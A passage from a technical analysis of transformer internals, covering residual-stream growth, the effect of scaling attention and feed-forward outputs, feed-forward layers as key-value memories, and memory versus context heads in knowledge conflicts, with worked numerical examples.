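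The difference also appears at moderate values of α. Multiplying the stream by α lengthens it without changing its direction, whereas multiplying $a$ by α turns the stream towards $a$, unless the two already lie on the same line. If $a$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to an incoming stream of length 7, ordinary addition turns the stream by about 8 degrees, compared with about 36 degrees when α = 5 and 66 when α = 16. The later sublayers then receive an input that may be unlike anything in training, and they add their outputs at full strength. Scaling $a$ does not directly prevent one of them from overwriting the answer from the prompt.

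An update that points partly along the stream behaves differently, because the parallel part changes only the stream's length. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between sublayer outputs and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it changes abruptly about halfway through the network. The same α could therefore have different geometric effects in the two halves of one model, even for the same type of sublayer.

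### How the stream grows with depth

How far an update can turn the stream depends on the update's length relative to the stream's. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter et al., 2025) gives a simple model of how the stream grows. If each of $L$ updates has length 1 and they point in independent random directions, their squared lengths add in expectation, so the expected squared length of the sum is $L$. The stream is then about $\sqrt{L}$ long, and the next update would need to be about that long to overwrite it.

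For Llama2-7B at layer 25, where CaLE worked best on CounterFact, this model gives a stream of length 7.1 after 50 sublayer updates. The remaining 14 updates add up to a length of 3.7. Multiplying the stream by 5 reduces the ratio of later to earlier contributions from 0.53 to 0.11 and adds a vector of length 28. Multiplying one sublayer's output by 5 adds a vector of length 4, so the same α makes a change about seven times as large in the stream as in the sublayer output. These figures only illustrate the scale of the mismatch, since real updates are neither equal in length nor independent.

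Measurements confirm that the stream grows, though by very different amounts:

| Source | Model | Growth in the stream's length |
|---|---|---|
| *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* | GPT-2 XL | 1.045 times per layer on average |
| *Intrinsic Structure* | GPT-2 small | 4.3 times over the layers analysed |
| *Intrinsic Structure* | Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times over the layers analysed |
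| *Intrinsic Structure* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times over the layers analysed |

The first figure comes from a forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, and implies a doubling about every 16 layers. The others come from *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), which also reports per-layer growth factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326 respectively. These factors imply that the analysed ranges differ in length, so the totals can't be used to rank the models. Using a single fixed prompt, *Transforming Rank* (2026) found that in trained GPT-2 models most of the growth occurs in the final blocks, while the ratio of each update to the stream falls with depth.

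Growth in the stream's length matters only because it changes the size of each update relative to the stream. Blake and colleagues prove that every pre-norm model has an exact equivalent whose stream doesn't grow at initialisation, as long as the updates keep the same proportions to the stream. But a sublayer can't adjust its output to the length of each token's stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that two streams with the same direction and different lengths produce the same sublayer output, which then turns the shorter stream much more than the longer one. A sublayer can learn an output size that suits the typical length at its depth, but the norm has removed the information about any particular token's length. When amplification makes the stream unusually long, later sublayers therefore still produce updates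 of roughly the usual size, which turn the stream less than usual.

Figliolia and Millidge regard the effect as a defect and designed an architecture without it. Their model keeps the length of the stream as a separate number and scales each update in proportion to it. In their experiments, standard models had streams up to 120 times as long as those of the redesigned ones. In this design, multiplying the stream by α would leave every later direction unchanged. The only effect would be greater confidence in the answer the model was already going to give, because it multiplies its logits by the final length. The benefit of amplification therefore depends on updates that don't grow with the stream.

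*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth of pre-norm streams as well known and divides the remedies into two groups. Some reduce what enters or leaves each sublayer, and others replace the single stream, for instance with several parallel ones. For the second group, an experiment that multiplies "the stream" by α must specify which streams to multiply.

### A worked example

Suppose that the vectors have only two coordinates, which are the scores of the answer in the prompt and of the remembered answer. The contributions are:

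| Contribution | Prompt's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stream | 2 | 0.5 |
| Attention output | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All later updates | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

The remembered answer wins 5 to 3. The later updates stay fixed in what follows, as does the feed-forward output when attention is scaled. The final norm divides both scores by the same number, so it can't change the winner. The stream after the block is (3, 1), the sum of the first three rows. Multiplying it by α gives a total of (3α, α + 4), and the prompt's answer wins once α exceeds 2. Scaling the feed-forward output gives (2.5 + 0.5α, 4.8 + 0.2α), so the prompt's answer wins only if α exceeds about 7.7. Scaling the attention output gives (2.5 + 0.5α, 4.7 + 0.3α), which requires an α above 11.

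| α | Scaling the stream | Scaling the feed-forward output | Scaling the attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| 2 | (6, 6) | (3.5, 5.2) | (3.5, 5.3) |
| 5 | (15, 9) | (5, 5.8) | (5, 6.2) |
| 16 | (48, 20) | (10.5, 8) | (10.5, 9.5) |

All three thresholds come from one formula. Let $D$ be the deficit of the prompt's answer in the unmodified model, here 2, and let $c$ be the amount by which the scaled component favours that answer. The prompt's answer wins when

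$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{D}{c} \qquad (c > 0).$$

The stream favours it by 2, the feed-forward output by 0.3 and the attention output by 0.2. Every component in this example pushes in the right direction, but the sublayers need a much larger α because each holds only a small part of the evidence. At α = 5, amplifying the stream works but amplifying either sublayer doesn't.

The numbers were chosen to produce this ranking, so they are not evidence about real models. Other numbers reverse it. If the earlier stream is (0.5, 2), the stream after the block favours the remembered answer, and amplifying it by any amount will not help. Scaling the feed-forward output would still work if α were above about 17.7. If a sublayer favours the remembered answer, $c$ is negative and amplifying that sublayer widens the deficit. The example also omits the recomputation of later updates, which could move the thresholds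 in either direction in a real model.

### Adding a fixed vector is the same at every site

Adding a vector $v$ to the attention output gives

$$h + (a + v) = (h + a) + v,$$

which is also what one gets by adding $v$ to the stream between the two sublayers. Adding it to the feed-forward output is likewise identical to adding it to the stream after the block. Everything downstream receives the same numbers in both cases. The identity requires the same vector, the same token positions and the same point in the computation. Adding $v$ to the stream *before* the attention sublayer is a different intervention, because attention then reads it.

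More generally, any change to a sublayer's output amounts to adding some vector to the stream. The choice of site determines how that vector depends on the input:

| Operation | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Stream after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $v$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Scale by α | $(\alpha - 1)a$ | $(\alpha - 1)m$ | $(\alpha - 1)h'$ |
| Set to zero | $-a$ | $-m$ | $-h'$ |
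| Replace with a value from another run | $a^* - a$ | $m^* - m$ | $h'^* - h'$ |

Each entry is the vector that the operation adds directly, where $a^*$, $m^*$ and $h'^*$ are the values from the other run. Only the first row is the same in every column. The choice of site therefore matters for scaling, removal, replacement and any other change that depends on the current activation, but not for adding a fixed vector at corresponding points. If steering gives different results at a sublayer's output and in the stream just after it, the vectors, strengths or positions must have differed.

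### When a norm cancels the scaling

In models with a second norm on each sublayer's output, such as Gemma 2, the identity for added vectors holds only if $v$ is added after that norm. Adding $v$ before the norm gives $\mathrm{norm}(a + v)$, which generally differs from $\mathrm{norm}(a) + v$. The norm keeps the total size fixed, so a large $v$ shrinks the original output's contribution.

The norm also cancels any positive constant applied before it, so even drastic scaling down does very little. If the raw output has a root mean square of 1 and the norm's small constant is $10^{-5}$, multiplying the output by 0.01 still leaves about 95% of the usual update, while multiplying it by 0 removes the update completely. An experimenter who scaled the raw attention output of such a model would get an almost flat curve and might conclude that the model doesn't depend on attention. Multiplying the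 norm's learned gains does change the size of the update.

It also matters where the factor is placed at the entrance of a sublayer. The input norm cancels a factor placed just before it. A factor α placed just after the norm reaches both the queries and the keys, so in a model without bias terms it multiplies the attention scores by α². Blake and colleagues trace this step by step through the Llama architecture. With α = 2, scores of 2 and 1 become 8 and 4, and the attention weights go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.98 and 0.02. The vectors that the head copies also double in length. In models that also normalise the queries and keys, such as the baseline that Franke and colleagues use, the attention weights stay the same and only the copied vectors grow.

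## Feed-forward layers as key-value stores of knowledge

Yuan and colleagues' argument about proportional increases depends on the premise that feed-forward layers store knowledge. This premise goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out that the layer's formula is almost the same as that of a key-value memory. A key-value memory is a network component that compares its input with a set of keys and returns the values attached to the matching keys.

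### A weighted sum of value vectors

Let $x$ be the normalised vector that the layer reads. The layer's output is the sum over neurons given earlier, with the activations written out:

$$m = \sum_u n_u w_u, \qquad n_u = f(x \cdot k_u)$$

The key $k_u$ is one column of $W_{\text{in}}$, and the value is the vector $w_u$. The function $f$ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a value contributes nothing when its key has a negative dot product with the input.

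Here is a layer with three neurons whose input is $x = (2, 1)$. As in the worked example above, the coordinates of the output are the scores of the answer in the prompt and of the remembered answer.

| Neuron | Key | Match $x \cdot k_u$ | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

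The output is (1, 2), which favours the remembered answer. Neuron 3's value would strongly favour the prompt's answer, but its key doesn't match.

Geva and colleagues say the only difference between feed-forward layers and the older memory networks is that memory networks used a softmax to turn the matches into weights that add up to 1. A feed-forward layer has no such limit, so its output vector gets longer when more keys match or when they match more strongly.

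### What the keys and values contain

The formula holds for any weights a layer of this type might have. To find out what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and, for each one, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

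The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65 to 80% of the retrieved texts. One key in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while keys in later layers responded more to meaning. The students saw only each key's strongest matches, but a typical input activates hundreds of neurons per layer, many of them presumably far below their maximum.

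Geva and colleagues multiplied each value $w_u$ by the output matrix, took the top-ranked token, and checked whether it was the next token in the text that most activated the corresponding key. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, although that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some of the clearest matches involve stock phrases. For example, one value promotes "part", and 92% of its key's top 50 texts continue with that word, as in "in large part".

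The match improves if one looks for concepts instead of exact next words. In the sequel, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's effect on a token $t$ into two factors. With $e_t$ for the token's column in the output matrix, the neuron adds

$$n_u \, (w_u \cdot e_t)$$

to the token's score. The product in brackets is fixed after training, and only $n_u$ depends on the input. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for a sample of value vectors. They could assign 55.1% of these tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors. One vector in GPT-2 promotes "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom".

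### From single neurons to the whole output

Uniform scaling multiplies the sum of all these contributions, which is harder to interpret than the individual contributions. In the 2020 experiments, the layer's top token differed from every neuron's top token in at least 68% of cases. In the follow-up study, excluding punctuation and common function words, annotators could link a concept to only 19.7% of the top tokens of whole outputs in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2.

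The layer's own top token also seldom ranks first after the update. In most of the 2020 examples, the stream's top token stayed first even though the feed-forward update favoured another. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a compromise that neither the stream nor the update had ranked first. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer works by vetoing the current top token. In the sequel, they found more evidence of promotion than of vetoing. Tokens rise because a few strong neurons push them up, and the tokens they displace receive scores near zero on average. In the last few layers, however, strong neurons often push the top token down.

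### Gated layers

Geva and colleagues studied models without gates, but Llama models have a gate. For these, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, extend the formula to

$$m = \sum_u (x \cdot k_u)\, \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_u)\, w_u,$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $g_u$ is the neuron's vector in the third matrix. They treat the gate as a factor that strengthens or weakens each match.

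In an ungated ReLU layer, an activation is never negative, so a neuron can only add its value vector. In a gated layer, activations can be negative. For example, a match of −2 with a gate input of 3 gives an activation of about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its value vector and lowers the scores of the tokens that the vector would normally promote. A list of a value vector's top tokens therefore doesn't tell us whether the neuron promotes or suppresses those tokens on a given prompt. Multiplying a gated layer's whole output by α still multiplies every term by α, so the proportionality argument applies to gated layers too.

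### Models with a built-in lookup memory

Another way to test the key-value view is to build a model that has to work that way. Jaiswal and colleagues trained models in which every feed-forward layer reads the token's initial vector $h_0$ instead of the stream:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)) + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{norm}(h_0))$$

Since $h_0$ depends only on the token, each layer has one fixed output per vocabulary entry, and one can precompute them all and store them in a table.

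These models work, but less well than ordinary ones. With 737 million parameters, the lookup model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for a standard model of the same size. A hybrid that used three-eighths of its feed-forward parameters to process the residual stream came close to the standard model. Token lookups can evidently replace much of what a feed-forward layer does, but some of it requires context.

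Jaiswal and colleagues also multiplied the feed-forward outputs of a lookup model with about a billion parameters by a constant, which makes theirs one of the few experiments on uniform feed-forward scaling. They only scaled down. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Their category | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Recall | 36.1 | 30.0 | 10.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Recall | 51.6 | 41.7 | 31.7 |
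| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 37.2 | 36.9 | 33.0 |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 70.2 | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| BoolQ | Reasoning | 62.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Winogrande | Reasoning | 52.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

They conclude that feed-forward layers matter more for recall than for reasoning, but two of the benchmarks are weak evidence for this. Winogrande offers two options, so a score of 52.3 is barely better than guessing and can't fall much further. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, which usually depends on the passage rather than on stored facts. The fairest comparison is between ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, because both generally have four options. Halving the feed-forward outputs removed about three-quarters of the model's margin over guessing on ARC-Easy and about a third on HellaSwag. The difference between recall and reasoning therefore holds, at least in a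 model whose feed-forward layers have no access to context.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026) kept feed-forward layers that read the stream and added a separate lookup table called Engram. Their baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a feed-forward layer consists of many smaller ones (the experts) and each token passes through only a few. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors and adds the result to the stream. To fit the table while keeping the total at 26.7 billion parameters, they reduced the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55.

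Engram's table improved reasoning more than factual recall, which would be unexpected if feed-forward layers were mainly stores of facts. The score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9 to 55.9, while scores on two tests of factual recall rose much less, from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA and from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary model needs several early layers to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens, and Engram frees those layers for other processing. Smaller models did best when the table had 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Predictions got worse when the table had a larger share, which suggests that a table can't replace the computation that experts perform.

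Engram also multiplies the retrieved vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the vector fits the current residual stream. If a name has several meanings and the table returns a vector for the wrong one, the gate can shrink that vector. Multiplying a whole feed-forward output by a constant scales it by the same factor whether or not it fits the stream.

### Facts or surface patterns

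Researchers disagree about whether the contents of these layers should be called "knowledge". In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied grammar with a method that others had used to trace a fact to a handful of "knowledge neurons". In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were.

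Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words such as "these" and "several", and also of "scattered", which is not a plural form but tends to occur with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The intervention reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues add that edits to stored facts often fail to carry over to reversed or reworded statements, and conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

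The small number of reversals is good evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact or a rule. It is weaker evidence about whole layers, since the remaining neurons may hold the same information. Whether to call the stored information "knowledge" or "patterns" depends partly on how consistent knowledge must be. The label makes little difference to scaling, because a constant multiplies a pattern of word use in the same way as a fact.

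Some feed-forward neurons take part in calculation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, identified neurons in Llama-3 models that contribute to arithmetic whether the problem appears as an equation, as Python code or in words. Such a neuron may respond, for example, when the result lies in a certain range. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activations of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The key-value formula still describes these neurons, but they store steps in a procedure rather than facts.

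Recalling a fact also takes more than one layer. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed connections between the components of GPT-2 medium one at a time and kept only those that mattered for a given type of fact. With less than 10% of the connections left, the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens in 73% of the cases used to find the connections, compared with 98% for the full model. Random selections of the same size scored zero. The results ranged from 100% for capital cities to 20% for the colours of fruit. The remaining connections ran through attention heads and feed-forward layers at many depths. Some heads moved information about the subject to the final token, while others responded to the relation, such as "official language". Amplifying one feed-forward layer therefore strengthens only one step of a longer process.

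### Feed-forward layers that amplify and cancel attention outputs

The store-of-knowledge view also leaves out that a feed-forward layer takes in what attention has just added to the residual stream, and may reinforce or cancel it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied this in GPT-2 small, using 225 prompts that ask for the capital of a country. It found that head 8 in layer 9 copies the country's name to the final token. That head's weights alone can turn some country names into capitals, so part of this knowledge is stored in attention.

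To describe the feed-forward layer that follows, they fitted its output as a combination of the incoming stream $h$, the outputs $a_i$ of the individual heads and a constant vector $b$:

$$m \approx b + c_h h + \sum_i c_i a_i$$

A positive coefficient means the layer reinforces a contribution, and a negative one means the layer cancels part of it. When Lv and colleagues replaced the real feed-forward outputs with fitted ones, the average logit of the correct capital hardly changed (13.08 compared with 13.15).

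They didn't scale the layer, but their coefficients show what scaling would do. The stream after the block is $h + a + m$, so each head's output has a total weight of $1 + c_i$. Multiplying $m$ by α changes this to $1 + \alpha c_i$:

| Contribution | Coefficient | Total weight, α = 1 | Total weight, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 8 (copies the country) | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Incoming stream | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
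| Head 6 | −0.17 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Head 4 | −0.26 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Head 11 | −0.64 | 0.36 | −2.20 |

The layer normally removes about two-thirds of head 11's output. With α = 5 it overshoots, leaving that output with the opposite sign and more than twice its original size. Scaling a layer that makes corrections can therefore add noise, even though every part of the layer's output grows by the same factor. These coefficients come from an approximate fit on one task in a small model, but the same problem would arise wherever a feed-forward layer partly cancels what is already in the residual stream.

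The feed-forward layer in layer 10 moves the capital above the country in the model's ranking. Its output is almost perpendicular to the output vectors of both names, so the logit lens detects neither in it. But when Lv and colleagues projected this layer's constant vector $b$ onto the plane of the two names, the projection had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital. Because $b$ is the same for every prompt, it can't encode which capital belongs to which country. It acts more like a general shift from countries to capitals, applied to a country name that attention supplied.

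In the last layer, by contrast, attention adds frequent tokens, and the feed-forward layer pushes the residual stream away from the correct answer and towards an average token. Undoing both effects raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. Amplifying that feed-forward layer would presumably suppress the answer further.

Some feed-forward components help the model use the prompt. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) identifies experts that, when active, make the model attend more to the prompt than the untuned model does. The probability of the correct answer then rises in the deeper layers. If a layer contains both these experts and others that retrieve competing facts, a single multiplier strengthens whichever are active.

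### What proportional scaling does

Multiplying the output by α gives

$$\alpha m = \sum_u (\alpha n_u)\, w_u.$$

The ratio between any two neurons' contributions stays the same, so Yuan and colleagues are right on this point. But the sum contains only what the current prompt has activated. In the Wikipedia model, between half and nine-tenths of a layer's neurons typically have zero activation, and they stay at zero for every α. Amplification therefore strengthens what the layer has just retrieved, not "all stored knowledge".

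The rest of the stream doesn't grow with it, as noted earlier. To see the effect, take two candidate answers, A and B. Let $s$ be A's lead over B in the rest of the stream, and $t$ its lead in the feed-forward output. If one reads the stream straight after the layer and leaves out the norm's division, which doesn't affect which answer is ahead, the odds are

$$\ln \frac{p_A}{p_B} = s + \alpha t.$$

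If $t$ is zero, scaling has no effect on this choice. Otherwise, it shifts the odds towards whichever answer the layer promotes, right or wrong.

In the three-neuron example, suppose that the stream before the layer is (3, 1.5), which points in the same direction as the layer's input. The prompt's answer leads by 1.5 in the stream and trails by 1 in the feed-forward output:

| α | Combined lead of the prompt's answer | Odds in its favour |
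|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 5 | −3.5 | 0.03 to 1 |

The prompt's answer is no longer the top prediction once α exceeds 1.5, even though the two active neurons stay in the same proportion to each other. Neuron 3, which could have raised that answer's score, remains inactive.

The formula covers only the direct effect. As derived earlier, the feed-forward output alone determines the prediction at very large α. Geva and colleagues (2022) found that 19.7% of the top tokens of feed-forward outputs in the Wikipedia model, and 34.2% in GPT-2, were function words or punctuation. Extreme amplification may therefore favour a word like "the" over both candidate answers.

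The scaling experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues also contradicts the idea that a proportional change has no effect, although they scaled down and used an unusual architecture. The tilt leads to a testable prediction for Llama2-7B on CounterFact. Yuan and colleagues' baseline scores imply that the model could already recall about a quarter of the facts. Amplifying a layer that recalls facts should help mainly with that quarter, where there is little left to gain, and should often hurt on the rest, where the model is likely to recall something wrong. The combined curve would then be flat or falling, much like the one they observed. If scaling had no effect, neither group's score would change. Yuan and colleagues didn't report the feed-forward results separately for the two groups.

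## What attention does and how sensitive it is to scaling

Yuan and colleagues attribute their attention results to a mechanism so "finely controlled" that amplification disrupts it. Assessing this explanation requires distinguishing an attention head's scores, which determine where it attends, from its value path, which determines what it copies. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the final output, which depends on both. Most other experiments on scaling attention change the scores, which has a very different effect.

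### Scaling the scores and scaling the output

Suppose a head at the final token gives tokens A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. As in the earlier examples, the first coordinate of each vector supports the answer in the prompt and the second supports the remembered answer.

| Token | Score | Weight | Weight with scores × 4 | Vector copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 | (2, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | (0, 3) |
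| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | (1, 1) |

With the ordinary weights, the head's output is (1.42, 0.82). Multiplying the output by 4 gives (5.68, 3.30), which is the same mixture at four times the length. Multiplying the scores by 4 instead gives (1.96, 0.05), because the head now copies almost entirely from A. This output is only about 20% longer than the original. If B had received the highest score, multiplying the scores would have favoured the remembered answer.

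Unlike output scaling, score scaling also has a limit. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the output of attention as a convex combination of values, a kind of weighted average. Such an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, and once a head puts all its weight on one token, larger scores change nothing.

Scaling up the sublayer's output also enlarges whatever the sublayer adds regardless of the prompt. The formula in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that, in models with bias terms, the attention output includes a vector that is the same for every input.

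### Memory heads and context heads

Yuan and colleagues cite two works to support "finely controlled". In the more closely related one, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues studied prompts that state a false capital, such as Rome for France, and then ask for the capital. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, so its reply shows whether it relied on memory (Paris) or on the context (Rome).

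Jin and colleagues began with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads each, and GPT-J. They applied the logit lens to sublayer outputs at the final token in GPT-2 XL and found that the model's eventual answer ranked first far more often in attention outputs than in feed-forward outputs. These cases were mostly in the second half of the network.

They then blocked attention from the final token to chosen parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time. In the middle and late layers, when GPT-2 XL was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. So the remembered answer also reaches the final token through attention. This complicates the account by Ma and colleagues, in which attention supplies evidence from the prompt and feed-forward layers overwrite it with memories.

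To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used gradients. For a head with output $H$, they computed the average size of $H^\top \partial L / \partial H$, where $L$ is the loss for a given answer. They describe this as the model's sensitivity to the head. It is, more specifically, a sensitivity to scaling, because the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} L(\alpha H)\right|_{\alpha = 1} = H^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial H}.$$

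They calculated each head's score twice, once with the remembered answer as the target and once with the answer from the context, and took the difference. They labelled the 5% of heads that most favoured memory "memory heads" and the 5% that most favoured context "context heads". GPT-2 XL has 60 of each. As a check, they applied the logit lens to individual heads and found that memory heads tend to output the remembered answer and context heads the answer in the prompt.

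The same derivative applies to a whole sublayer. Adding up the products for all its heads gives the rate at which the loss changes as one amplifies the entire attention output. Heads that help and heads that hurt have opposite signs, so the sum can be close to zero even if every head matters. Jin and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so their scores can't show whether this happens.

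### What pruning the heads did

For their intervention, Jin and colleagues replaced the gradient with path patching, a more direct test. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, in which a placeholder token replaced either the false capital or the country. Then they reran the original prompt with every head fixed at its original output except one, whose output they took from the corrupted run. They scored that head by the resulting shift between the two answers.

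They then set the outputs of the heads that worked most against the desired answer to zero. They chose the share of heads to prune with 200 development examples, and 5% was usually a good choice. In Llama2-7B, this means about 51 of 1,024 heads. The table shows the percentage of answers from memory, followed by the percentage from the context:

| Model | Unmodified | Pruned to favour memory | Pruned to favour context |
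|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 40.8 | 97.9 / 0.6 | 27.5 / 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 / 62.5 | 93.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 99.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.3 / 53.7 | 98.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 97.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 / 40.3 | 95.0 / 0.6 | 18.6 / 76.1 |

Across eight models, pruning raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7% and the average use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. A written instruction to rely on the context did almost as well, with an average of 85.3%, but an instruction to rely on memory instead reduced the use of memory to 20.8%.

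Heads identified using facts about capital cities also affected other kinds of facts. In Llama2-7B, pruning them raised the share of answers about official languages that came from memory from 18.8% to 73.7%. But when Jin and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B to favour context, the share of answers about continents that came from the context fell from 80.8% to 44.1%. Only 1.6% came from memory, so more than half matched neither source. They acknowledge that they didn't test how pruning affects a model's general abilities, and that the heads may have other functions.

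The gains were smaller on real questions with retrieved passages. In three models, pruning 3% of the heads raised recall of the correct answer by 4.8 points on average, and pruning 5% raised it by only 2.6. (The improvement of 6.2 points that Jin and colleagues report combines pruning with an instruction to use the context.)

### Opposed heads under a single multiplier

Llama2-7B is also the model in which Yuan and colleagues compared the three sites, and it evidently contains heads that favour each source. Multiplying the whole attention output by α strengthens both kinds by the same factor. In the following example, each number is the amount by which a component favours the prompt's answer over the remembered one:

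| Intervention | Context head | Memory head | Rest of the stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole output × 2 | 4.0 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Whole output × 5 | 10.0 | −9.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Context head × 2 | 4.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Memory head removed | 2.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

With α = 5, both heads contribute five times as much, but the remembered answer still scores highest, and it would until α exceeded 7.5. Doubling only the context head's contribution, or removing the memory head, is enough to change the answer.

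The effect of uniform scaling depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so it can easily change sign. If the context head contributes 1.7 on another prompt instead of 2.0, the total attention output favours the remembered answer by 0.1, and multiplying it by 5 widens the deficit from 1.6 to 2.0. This sensitivity, which requires only that heads oppose each other, could be what Yuan and colleagues mean by "noise amplification", and it would fit their fluctuating curves. The two heads cancel only along the direction that separates the two answers, so scaling also multiplies anything else they add to the stream by 5.

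This explanation is incomplete because the comparison of sites used true statements, while Jin and colleagues studied false ones. When the model knows a fact and the prompt states it correctly, memory heads and context heads should support the same answer. They are more likely to conflict on the facts that Llama2-7B couldn't recall, where memory heads may supply a wrong answer, but nobody seems to have measured this.

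Heads oppose each other in other tasks too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences where one name appears twice and the other is the correct continuation. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it identifies one head in each that attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. The heads' direct contributions are −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27 respectively.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports what happened when growing numbers of retrieval heads, which bring information from the prompt to the final token, were removed from six Pythia models. Their removal also reduced the suppression that other heads normally exert, which partly made up for the loss. Of all the evidence on attention, this comes closest to showing a balance between heads, but the balance is hardly delicate, since it absorbs some of the damage. The study doesn't test the effect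 of strengthening retrieval heads.

Attention sublayers at different depths can also have opposing effects. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, copied attention outputs at the final token from one run into another to change which answer the model gave. Copying them over a continuous range of layers was enough to make the new answer readable from the residual stream, but attention outputs in some later layers then suppressed it, so those had to be replaced too. Amplifying one of these "inhibition layers" would presumably suppress the answer further, even if all the heads within that layer agreed.

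### Heads whose effect depends on the prompt

The division into memory heads and context heads is less stable than Jin and colleagues' results suggest. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from a Gemma model on two kinds of prompt. One kind contained a single false sentence about a capital, and the other elaborated the same falsehood in a persuasive paragraph. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case. For two of these heads, removal lowered that probability when the prompt was the paragraph. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, changed the probability by +0.13 with the single sentence and by −0.17 with the paragraph.

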